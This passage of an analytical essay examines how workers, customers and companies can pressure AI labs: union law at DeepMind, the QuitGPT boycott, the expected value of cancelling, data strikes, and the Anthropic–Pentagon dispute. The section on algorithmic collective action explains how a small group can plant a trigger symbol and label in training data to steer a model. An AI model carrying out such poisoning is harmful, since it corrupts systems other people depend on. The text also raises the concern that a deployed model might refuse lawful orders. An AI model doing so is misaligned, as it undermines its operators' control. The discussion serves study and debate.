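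Google rejected voluntary recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this gave the two sides 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could turn to the committee. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) forecast a formal ballot "in the coming months".

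The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December. By then it was due to cover 1,200 people, and Steinhorn writes that the union will win if more of them vote yes than no. Before April 2026, the rules also required yes votes from at least 40% of those covered, which here would have been 480 people. The organisers hope more than half will vote, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss the result as the view of a few activists.

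Another recent law gives British unions a right to enter workplaces. After it passed, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Recruiting in person could partly replace the mailing lists that Google closed.

Even if the union won the ballot, Google would not have to discuss its work for the Pentagon. When Google declined to recognise the union, it said the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", and management now argues that staff may not negotiate over which contracts they work on. British law largely supports management's position, because compulsory recognition covers only those three subjects. The union would have to persuade or pressure Google to discuss military work.

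Coordinated refusal by employees might be able to slow risky AI deployment. DeepMind's researchers are much harder to replace than most Google employees, and according to Steinhorn, Google has avoided layoffs at DeepMind for years because it worries about losing people. New recruits may take so long to train that the models they learned about are out of date by the time they are ready. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, though she did not suggest one was close.

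### What labour law protects

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this protection can cover political causes, but only if the cause relates to the workers' interests as employees. The law clearly covered the 4,500 people who asked Google for protection from layoffs. Employees who object to the Pentagon's use of Gemini have a weaker claim, unless they can connect the objection to their own working conditions, for example by asking for the right to refuse an assignment.

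Legal protection depends on how employees refuse as well as what they refuse over. American law generally does not protect people who stay at work but refuse part of their duties, so a "research strike" limited to Gemini would be risky in the United States. The law also does not protect people who occupy an office. Employers may permanently replace lawful strikers unless the strike is about the employer's own breach of labour law. Supervisors and managers have almost no protection under the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves out many of the senior people whose departure would hurt a company most.

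A union can also break the law by refusing work for political reasons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that their union had organised an illegal boycott, even though it wanted nothing from the shipping firms it harmed. A union that told its members not to serve one of their employer's customers might face a similar claim.

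In Britain an employer can sue a union for organising a strike unless the strike follows a proper ballot and concerns a trade dispute. Such a dispute must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as the terms of employment or the allocation of work. If the union meets these conditions, the employer may not dismiss members for taking part. The same rules apply to unions the employer has not recognised, so DeepMind's staff could in principle strike lawfully even if they lost the recognition ballot.

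*BBC v Hearn* (1977) shows how the wording of a demand can affect whether a refusal counts as a trade dispute. BBC technicians had threatened to stop the broadcast of a football cup final from reaching apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a term in its members' contracts allowing them to refuse such broadcasts.

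The demand that Google stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries is much like the technicians' threat. The right to refuse a project on moral grounds is close to the contract term that Denning described, so a strike for that right would have a better chance in court. But Parliament has tightened the definition of a trade dispute since 1977, and a judge might decide that the strike was mainly about foreign policy. Organisers therefore have a legal reason to start with the smaller demand, the right to refuse. If enough people at DeepMind used that right, Google might struggle to staff the military work anyway.

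### Whether to quit or stay

Many people who dislike what their company is doing stay because they expect someone less cautious to replace them. Suppose four of the ten people who review an AI company's launches regularly object to dangerous ones, and three objections are enough to hold up a launch. If the four resign and only one of their replacements is as cautious, the company has one regular objector left, which is too few to hold up a launch. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that the organisation then faces less pressure to improve.

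Hassabis made a similar argument about his own position. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure within Google, he decided to rely on trust and a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon agreement, perhaps the clearest test Google's principles would ever face, and that the objectors got no binding limits. People who stay also have shares, friends at work and a reputation tied to the company, which make it harder to object.

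Turner is persuasive about this contract but less so about staying in general. The government was threatening companies that refused, so insiders probably had less influence over the Pentagon agreement than over most decisions. Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review, and such reviews need insiders willing to object. Employees who stay can also vote in the union ballot and warn colleagues about contracts that management has not announced.

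Turner thinks that people who publicly pledged never to support autonomous weapons have three honest choices once their employer sells AI without enforceable limits: explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or leave. If they stay and say nothing, managers and governments learn that they can ignore the next pledge too.

Where people go after they quit also matters. A researcher who leaves Google for a rival with the same Pentagon terms withholds labour from one company but gives it to another. Turner avoided this by turning down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and remaining unemployed, a considerable personal sacrifice.

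Hirschman also saw that people have more influence if they can credibly threaten to leave. An employee who is ready to resign can therefore often do more by joining colleagues in making that threat before a decision, with a specific demand, than by resigning afterwards. For the threat to be credible, at least some of those making it must be prepared to leave.

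## What consumer boycotts and data strikes cost AI companies

Customers can also threaten to leave a company, and they risk much less than its employees do. But one customer leaving does little damage. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month brings OpenAI $240 a year, so it would take more than 2,000 cancellations to match the loss of one engineer who cost $500,000 to replace.

Boycotters can hurt a company by reducing its sales or by damaging its reputation, and one can happen without the other. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) calls the loss of money or customers "market disruption" and harm to a company's image, which usually comes through press coverage, "mediated disruption."

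### Which boycotts win concessions

Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, searched five national newspapers for boycotts of companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005 and found 133. Earlier research had suggested that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which used boycotts from the same years, King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined.

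Lost sales matter less than most organisers expect. King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Many people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others were never its customers. King gives the example of animal rights activists boycotting the fried-chicken chain KFC.

Bad publicity can still cost a company's owners money. Kellogg School (2011) reports King's finding that a boycotted company's share price fell by nearly 1%, relative to what the whole market's movement would have predicted, for each day of national newspaper coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought boycotts more coverage but had no measurable effect on the share price when organisers announced the boycott.

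Journalists may write more about boycotts that already look likely to win, so these findings do not prove that press coverage forces companies to concede. King's sample also leaves out boycotts that none of the five newspapers covered, so an obscure campaign's odds of success are probably worse than one in four.

### Goya and Bud Light

Sales can even rise after a call for a boycott. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food brand, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to support the company. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) studied the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020. Sales rose by 22% in the two weeks after the remarks, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino customers,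 Goya's core market, did not significantly cut their purchases. *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (Kellogg Insight, 2023) reports that only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya and could boycott it, while any shopper could join the buycott.

The boycott of Bud Light lasted much longer. It began in April 2023, after the beer brand worked with the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney on a social media post. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28% in the first three months. They were down by 32% at the end of the year, by which time shops and bars had given the brand less space. According to Everything PR's *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026), the brand had still not recovered in November 2026.

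Bud Light drinkers could switch to a nearly identical beer, and many of them drank where friends could see the label. ChatGPT users also have close substitutes, but usually nobody can see which chatbot they are using. A ChatGPT boycott should therefore be easy to join and almost as easy to abandon unnoticed.

### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT started in early February 2026 as a campaign to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT. Its organisers objected mainly on political grounds, because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a fund supporting Trump, and the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. The organisers also complained, according to Futurism, that ChatGPT worsened mental-health crises by flattering its users and making them dependent, and that OpenAI's leaders had lied.

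QuitGPT's organisers describe themselves as democracy activists and say they do not oppose AI in general. They chose ChatGPT because it was the biggest chatbot and, in their view, fragile. On their website, they argued that OpenAI was losing market share, that it was losing far more money than it earned, and that many of its young, progressive users did not know about the alternatives.

The organisers' figures grew quickly, but they counted different things. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 signed pledges to cancel. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that the campaign's website was already claiming 700,000 participants in February. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) put the claim at 1.5 million by 2 March, and it soon rose to 2.5 million. Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026)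 gave four million in June. These larger totals include people who only shared a post about the boycott.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, the organisers claimed four and a half million participants but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 participants. The interview's introduction, however, credits the campaign with more than four million cancellations.

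Independent figures show that users reacted suddenly at the end of February. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, hours after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing similar work. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday. Downloads of the app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday.

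These percentages do not show how many people left. A 295% rise could be from 1,000 uninstalls to 3,950, or from a million to 3.95 million. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* describes 9% as the app's average daily churn, but the figure is more likely the usual day-to-day change in uninstalls. An app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose half of them in about a week.

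Sensor Tower's monthly figures suggest that the reaction had mostly faded by April. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 78% in the year to April, so uninstalls per user were only about 30% higher than a year before (2.32 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 1.30). Annual user growth had fallen from 168% in January to that 78%, and the boycott and competition from other chatbots may each explain part of the slowdown.

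### What OpenAI changed, and why

On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI published new terms. The original contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this wording left the Pentagon free to analyse location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers.

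The new terms forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly cover purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further agreement to use OpenAI's services. These changes narrowed the deployment but did not delay it.

They also left much unresolved. A lawyer could argue that surveillance was not "intentional" if it was a by-product of other work. The clause on autonomous weapons was unchanged and still barred the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons anyway, because they would run only in the cloud. When Axios reported on the new surveillance terms, neither side had formally signed them.

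Lost subscriptions are very unlikely to have forced OpenAI to act within three days, since few of the people who cancelled would have had a monthly payment due by then. Bad publicity can work that fast, and Sam Altman's apology to staff was largely about how the deal had looked. Altman himself asked the Pentagon to rework the deal.

Other people were also pressing OpenAI. The Decoder credits both the employees who publicly questioned the deal and the users who moved to Claude, which reached number one in Apple's App Store. Fortune (2026) describes criticism from AI researchers and policy experts. The Pentagon also gave up little by agreeing if, as it said, it had no intention of spying on Americans.

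QuitGPT had less success with its original complaint. It had campaigned over Brockman's donation for about three weeks before the Pentagon deal, and in the later interview its organisers were still demanding that OpenAI's executives stop making such donations. OpenAI gave way on the issue that journalists, experts and its own staff had all raised, which fits King's findings. The boycott probably added to the company's embarrassment by giving reporters a number to report, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI would have kept the old terms without it.

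### The revenue at stake

Suppose that all 2.5 million people whom QuitGPT claimed in early March had been paying $20 a month, and that they all cancelled for a year. OpenAI would have lost

2,500,000 × $20 × 12 = $600 million.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A loss of $600 million would be 1.2% of that.

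The campaign was even smaller relative to OpenAI's user base. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users at a time when QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion across the company that September. If the two figures are comparable, OpenAI gained roughly 300 million users in seven months, or 120 for every participant QuitGPT had claimed.

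The true loss must have been far below $600 million. Many of the 2.5 million had only shared a post, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. Some subscribers who cancelled would have left anyway, and others will have come back. OpenAI also saves what it would have spent on computing for those who left. On the organisers' own estimate of 200,000 cancellations, the loss is $48 million a year, or about 0.1% of revenue. For comparison, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) puts OpenAI's one-year Pentagon contract from 2025 at up to $200 million.

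The organisers also claimed that the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. That is 31 times the yearly revenue from 200,000 subscriptions, and OpenAI had no public share price to check it against. Still, by June OpenAI was considering selling shares, and a company that hopes to do that has reason to worry about any sign of slower growth.

A boycott could cost AI companies much more if large customers joined. The organisers say one campaigner at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Ending it would cost OpenAI as much as losing over 4,000 individual subscribers.

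### Moving to a rival chatbot

The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the QuitGPT boycott in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, argues that the great boycotts succeeded because taking part was as easy as buying a different brand of coffee. QuitGPT made it easy by recommending open-source models on its website and telling people who wanted a mainstream chatbot that even Claude or Gemini was better than ChatGPT.

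The same replacements keep the boycott from reducing AI use. Someone who switches from a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription to a Claude one at the same price moves $240 a year from OpenAI to Anthropic and uses as much AI as before. Switching may satisfy a person who objects only to OpenAI's conduct, but it does not slow the field and may help a rival lab catch up.

Tesla's American customers seem to have switched similarly. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared new car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter. The researchers estimate that Musk's political activities had reduced Tesla's sales by between 1 and 1.26 million cars by April 2025, and that nearly all of the lost customers bought another company's electric or hybrid car instead.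 Industry analysts consulted for Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) doubted that the effect was so large, since Tesla sold only about 671,000 cars in the United States in its best year. Even if the total is too high, the researchers could still be right about where the customers went.

Customers can still reward caution by switching to a company that has accepted a limit on its own conduct. Other companies may then conclude that restraint attracts customers. But a company that gave up a contract worth $200 million a year would need about 833,000 new subscribers at $20 a month to replace the revenue, and more to cover the cost of serving them.

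Customers who switch also have to keep checking whether their new company deserves their business. Someone who left ChatGPT for Gemini in March because of OpenAI's Pentagon deal was paying a company that had signed a similar deal by the end of April.

A boycott of every AI company would avoid this problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for one in September 2026. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the leading labs are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent. Such a boycott would reduce AI use, but it conflicts with Bregman's rule that boycotts should be easy, because people would have to give up chatbots altogether, which becomes harder as others rely on them more.

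### Whether one cancellation matters

A subscriber may reasonably doubt that one cancellation makes any difference to a company of OpenAI's size. The expected benefit of cancelling is the chance that it decides the outcome multiplied by the value of that outcome. The same calculation applies to the engineers tempted to free-ride, but a subscriber can count the value to everyone affected, not just to one person.

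Suppose the company will add a safeguard once cancellations reach a certain number, which is equally likely to be any number from 100,001 to 300,000. If the total is in that range, one more cancellation has a 1 in 200,000 chance of triggering the safeguard. If the safeguard is worth $10 million to the public, the expected benefit of cancelling is $50, which may well exceed the inconvenience. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defended this kind of reasoning in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken.

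Critics reply that companies do not respond to single customers. Managers look at monthly totals, which vary by thousands for reasons unrelated to any boycott, and nobody will treat 200,000 cancellations differently from 199,999. The philosopher Mark Budolfson raised a similar objection to Kagan's argument, pointing out that waste and spare stock in a supply chain can absorb the effect of one purchase.

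This objection lowers the value of a cancellation, but not always to zero. If 200,000 cancellations together raise the chance of a concession by ten percentage points, each one raises it by one in two million on average, which is worth $5 for the same safeguard. A cancellation may be worth much more than this average during a week of headlines and nothing in a quiet month. If King is right about publicity, subscribers can often add more by telling a reporter why they left than by leaving.

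### Withholding and altering data

Users give AI companies data as well as money, and the companies train models on much of that data. In a data strike, people withhold it, for example by leaving a service, deleting their posts or refusing to let companies train on their conversations. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) treats data strikes as one form of "data leverage", alongside coordinated changes to the data that people continue to supply.

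A data strike usually has to be very large to hurt a model's performance much, because the remaining users supply similar data. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of training examples. Losing 1% of the examples then raises the error rate by about 0.1%, and losing half raises it by only about 7%. The company may also keep the data it collected before the strike. People with rare data, such as specialists who label scans of an unusual disease, have more leverage because few people can replace them.

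A small group can sometimes achieve more by altering its data. Moritz Hardt and colleagues worked out how small in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), and *Performative Prediction* (2023) summarises their model. A share *α* of users forms a collective and changes its data in an agreed way. The company then trains on the mixture

*P* = *αP*\* + (1 − *α*)*P*₀,

where *P*\* is the collective's altered data and *P*₀ is everyone's ordinary data.

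Imagine a freelancing website that uses AI to sort résumés by profession. Members of the collective all put the same unusual symbol in their résumés and label them "software engineer". If the plan works, the system learns to give that label to any résumé containing the symbol. Let *S* be the share of résumés for which adding the symbol produces the label. If the system makes the best possible predictions from its training data, then

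*S* ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) × *Δξ*.

Here *ξ* is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. *Δ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly those résumés point to some other profession. Rearranging gives a critical mass, a size that guarantees a chosen success rate *S*\*:

*α* = *Δξ* / (1 − *S*\* + *Δξ*).

In the worst case, where *Δ* is 1, a collective needs about 1% of users to reach 90% success if one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the symbol, and about 9% if one in 100 does. It can be this small because it only has to outweigh the few other people whose résumés contain the symbol. When Hardt and colleagues trained language models on tens of thousands of real résumés from a freelancing platform, very small collectives gained substantial control, much as the theory predicted.

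However, the members have changed how the system responds to one symbol, and the website can still launch it on time. Researchers have mostly applied the tactic to narrower aims, such as getting little-known musicians recommended more often or raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. The tactic is better suited to bargaining over how a system treats people than to stopping the system.

Research since 2025 has considered what happens when groups compete or make mistakes. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) models several groups with different sizes and goals acting at once. Groups can easily undermine each other's efforts. If 1% of users pair a symbol with "software engineer" while 1.2% pair the same symbol with "translator", the system's best guess when it sees the symbol is "translator", and the smaller group achieves nothing. Because separate groups rarely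 know each other's full plans, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on success that each group can calculate from partial knowledge of the others.

*Sync or Sink* (2025) found that members' mistakes, especially in the labels, also weaken a collective. A collective of 2% in which only half the members follow the instructions correctly may do worse than one of 1.2% in which everyone does. Organisers may therefore gain more from training existing members than from recruiting new ones.

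Companies can make it harder for a collective to influence a model by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the effect of any one person's data. They can also filter out suspicious data. The amount of text a frontier lab trains on is another obstacle. If the lab uses ten trillion words, a million people would each have to write 100,000 words to supply 1% of them. A collective would need far less text if it chose a symbol almost nobody else used, but it would then control only how the model responded to that symbol.

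Altering data can also harm people who have no part in the dispute. Suppose doctors mislabel scans to stop a hospital from using a diagnostic system they consider unsafe. The hospital may postpone the launch if it notices the errors, but otherwise it will deploy a system the protest has made more dangerous for patients.

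## Whether someone else takes up the refused work

Project Maven continued after Google's employees won their dispute over it. The data-analysis company Palantir took over the work after Google's contract ended in 2019, and by 2026 its investment in Maven had grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Still, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that the break with Google set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how much of the refused work others take up, and how quickly.

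### "If we don't do it, someone else will"

People often use this argument to defend work that they would otherwise admit is wrong. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most of us are reluctant to take it seriously in such cases, but that it is very hard to answer for anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences. For a company that a customer has asked to supply a dangerous AI system, the argument has five premises:

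1. If the company refuses, another supplier will take the work.
2. The other supplier's product will be as good.
3. It will arrive as soon.
4. The other supplier will be neither more careless nor more careful.
5. Only the outcome matters.

If all five are true, refusing changes nothing and the company may as well take the money.

There is likely to be another supplier when several firms sell similar products, as they do with chatbots, but there may not be one when a single factory makes a drug. Rivals that could do the work may also not want it, because they share the refuser's objection or fear the publicity.

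If the replacement is worse, the customer can do less with it, which may narrow the deployment. But a customer who goes ahead anyway may do more harm than it would have with the original. An army that loses its most accurate image-recognition system and picks targets with a worse one will hit more of the wrong buildings.

Even a perfect replacement takes time to put in place. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret work. A rival starting that process from scratch might need as long, but one that already has clearance could be ready in weeks.

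Refusal does harm if the replacement is more careless. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job researching them, and if he declines, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences count, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the importance of George spending his life on a project he abhors.

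That is an objection to the fifth premise. Glover discusses a similar one from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a lie may even come to dominate the world, "but not through me". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, adds that it can be unfair not to do your part even when your part makes no difference. These are respectable reasons to refuse, but an engineer who acts on them keeps a clear conscience and may not delay deployment.

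Glover also described spirals, in which a small act has large effects later. For example, as a political party loses votes, people see less point in voting for it, and it loses more. A refusal might start a spiral too. Even if a rival replaces everything the first company withheld and the deployment goes ahead on time, a second company may find it easier to refuse the next one. Punishing the first company could just as well start the opposite spiral, in which companies become less willing to refuse.

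### How much is left after replacement

Once the replacement is in place, the lasting reduction in supply is

share refused × (1 − share replaced).

Until then the customer also goes without the part that rivals will eventually replace. Measured in months of total supply, this temporary loss is

share refused × share replaced × months until replacement.

Suppose a company that supplies 30% of the AI a customer uses for some purpose refuses to continue, and after six months its rivals replace 90% of what it supplied. The lasting reduction is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. The temporary loss is 0.30 × 0.90 × 6, or 1.62 months of total supply. Over the first two years the customer loses 2.34 months of supply, just under 10%, and more than three quarters of that loss falls in the first six months.

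The refusers would gain more if replacement took longer. If it took 18 months instead of six, the two-year loss would rise from 10% to 23%. But if rivals filled the gap steadily over six months, instead of all at once at the end, the temporary loss would be halved.

These losses of supply may not delay the use that the refusers fear, because a customer with 70% of its usual supply will probably give up its least valuable uses first. The temporary loss also disappears if the refuser keeps supplying until the replacement is ready.

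### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the military used its model.

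In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was making the same demand of four leading labs. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the new wording.

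Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

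On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The two sides kept talking. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator Emil Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

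Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The cases have gone in opposite directions:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic".
- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

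Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both the California ruling and the designation that the Washington court upheld still stand.

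### What the Pentagon lost

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. Nolan reports that xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by May. Workers at several of these companies had urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing, but none did.

Replacing the software took much longer than signing contracts. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the transition would take more than a month, and that American forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini on the military's general AI portal until 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By 10 September about 90% of classified work had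 moved to other models. A BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The whole replacement took just over seven months. Claude had been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so a sudden withdrawal could have been very disruptive. But Anthropic had offered to help with the changeover, and Hegseth had ordered it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The military kept the old model while it installed the new ones, so the temporary loss was close to zero.

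In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael says the change has "been great". He claims that soldiers who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had a strong interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the government portal, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to email. Civilian agencies, at least, did not think Anthropic's products were easy to replace. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they were still asking for the company's Mythos model in June.

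The substitute suppliers also set weaker limits. OpenAI announced prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but its contract was still looser than Anthropic's terms, and Google's was looser than OpenAI's. Someone worried about the two uses Anthropic had refused might conclude that the Pentagon had replaced a cautious supplier with less cautious ones. But Anthropic could never check whether the Pentagon obeyed its limits, so the switch may have reduced protection less than the contracts suggest.

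No public evidence shows that the Pentagon postponed a surveillance programme or an autonomous weapon because of Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal probably helped narrow OpenAI's contract. According to Scientific American, OpenAI eventually added the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI's critics would have had a much weaker case if Anthropic had not just given up the same business over those guardrails.

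The dispute also made the next refusal less powerful. Michael said it was a mistake to have relied on one model, whichever company made it, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies. If one of four equal suppliers refuses, the others have to replace only a quarter of the supply, and they already have clearance and trained users.

### Whether a company should have a say

The government made both a practical and a democratic argument against Anthropic. Michael argued in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission, in real time, if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An army has good reason to avoid a weapon if using it could require the manufacturer's permission.

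Judge Lin found little support for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The practical argument is stronger if it concerns reliability rather than sabotage, which is roughly how the appeals court saw it. Claude might refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it, even if no one at the company intervened.

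The democratic objection to a company's refusal is that voters can't remove its chief executive as they can a president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but thinks it shouldn't become embedded in military systems and then reserve "a private veto over lawful operations".

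This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else will do the work. A company has something like a veto only if nobody can replace it, and if the Pentagon has many other vendors, elected officials can carry on with a different one. Hegseth claimed both that Anthropic was replaceable and that it was seizing a veto, but for the most part only the first turned out to be true.

Thayer's version holds up better against this reply, because replacing Claude took seven months, partly during wartime. A supplier that withdrew overnight could have coerced the government. But Anthropic had stated its limits from the beginning, and the Pentagon had accepted them before asking to change the terms. Amodei also publicly conceded that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

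It also matters which elected officials decide. Congress has neither authorised nor clearly forbidden the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared, and agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from brokers. A company that refuses where the law is unclear overrules the executive's reading of the law, not a decision by Congress. Some soldiers agree with Anthropic on the substance. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote that no current language model should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

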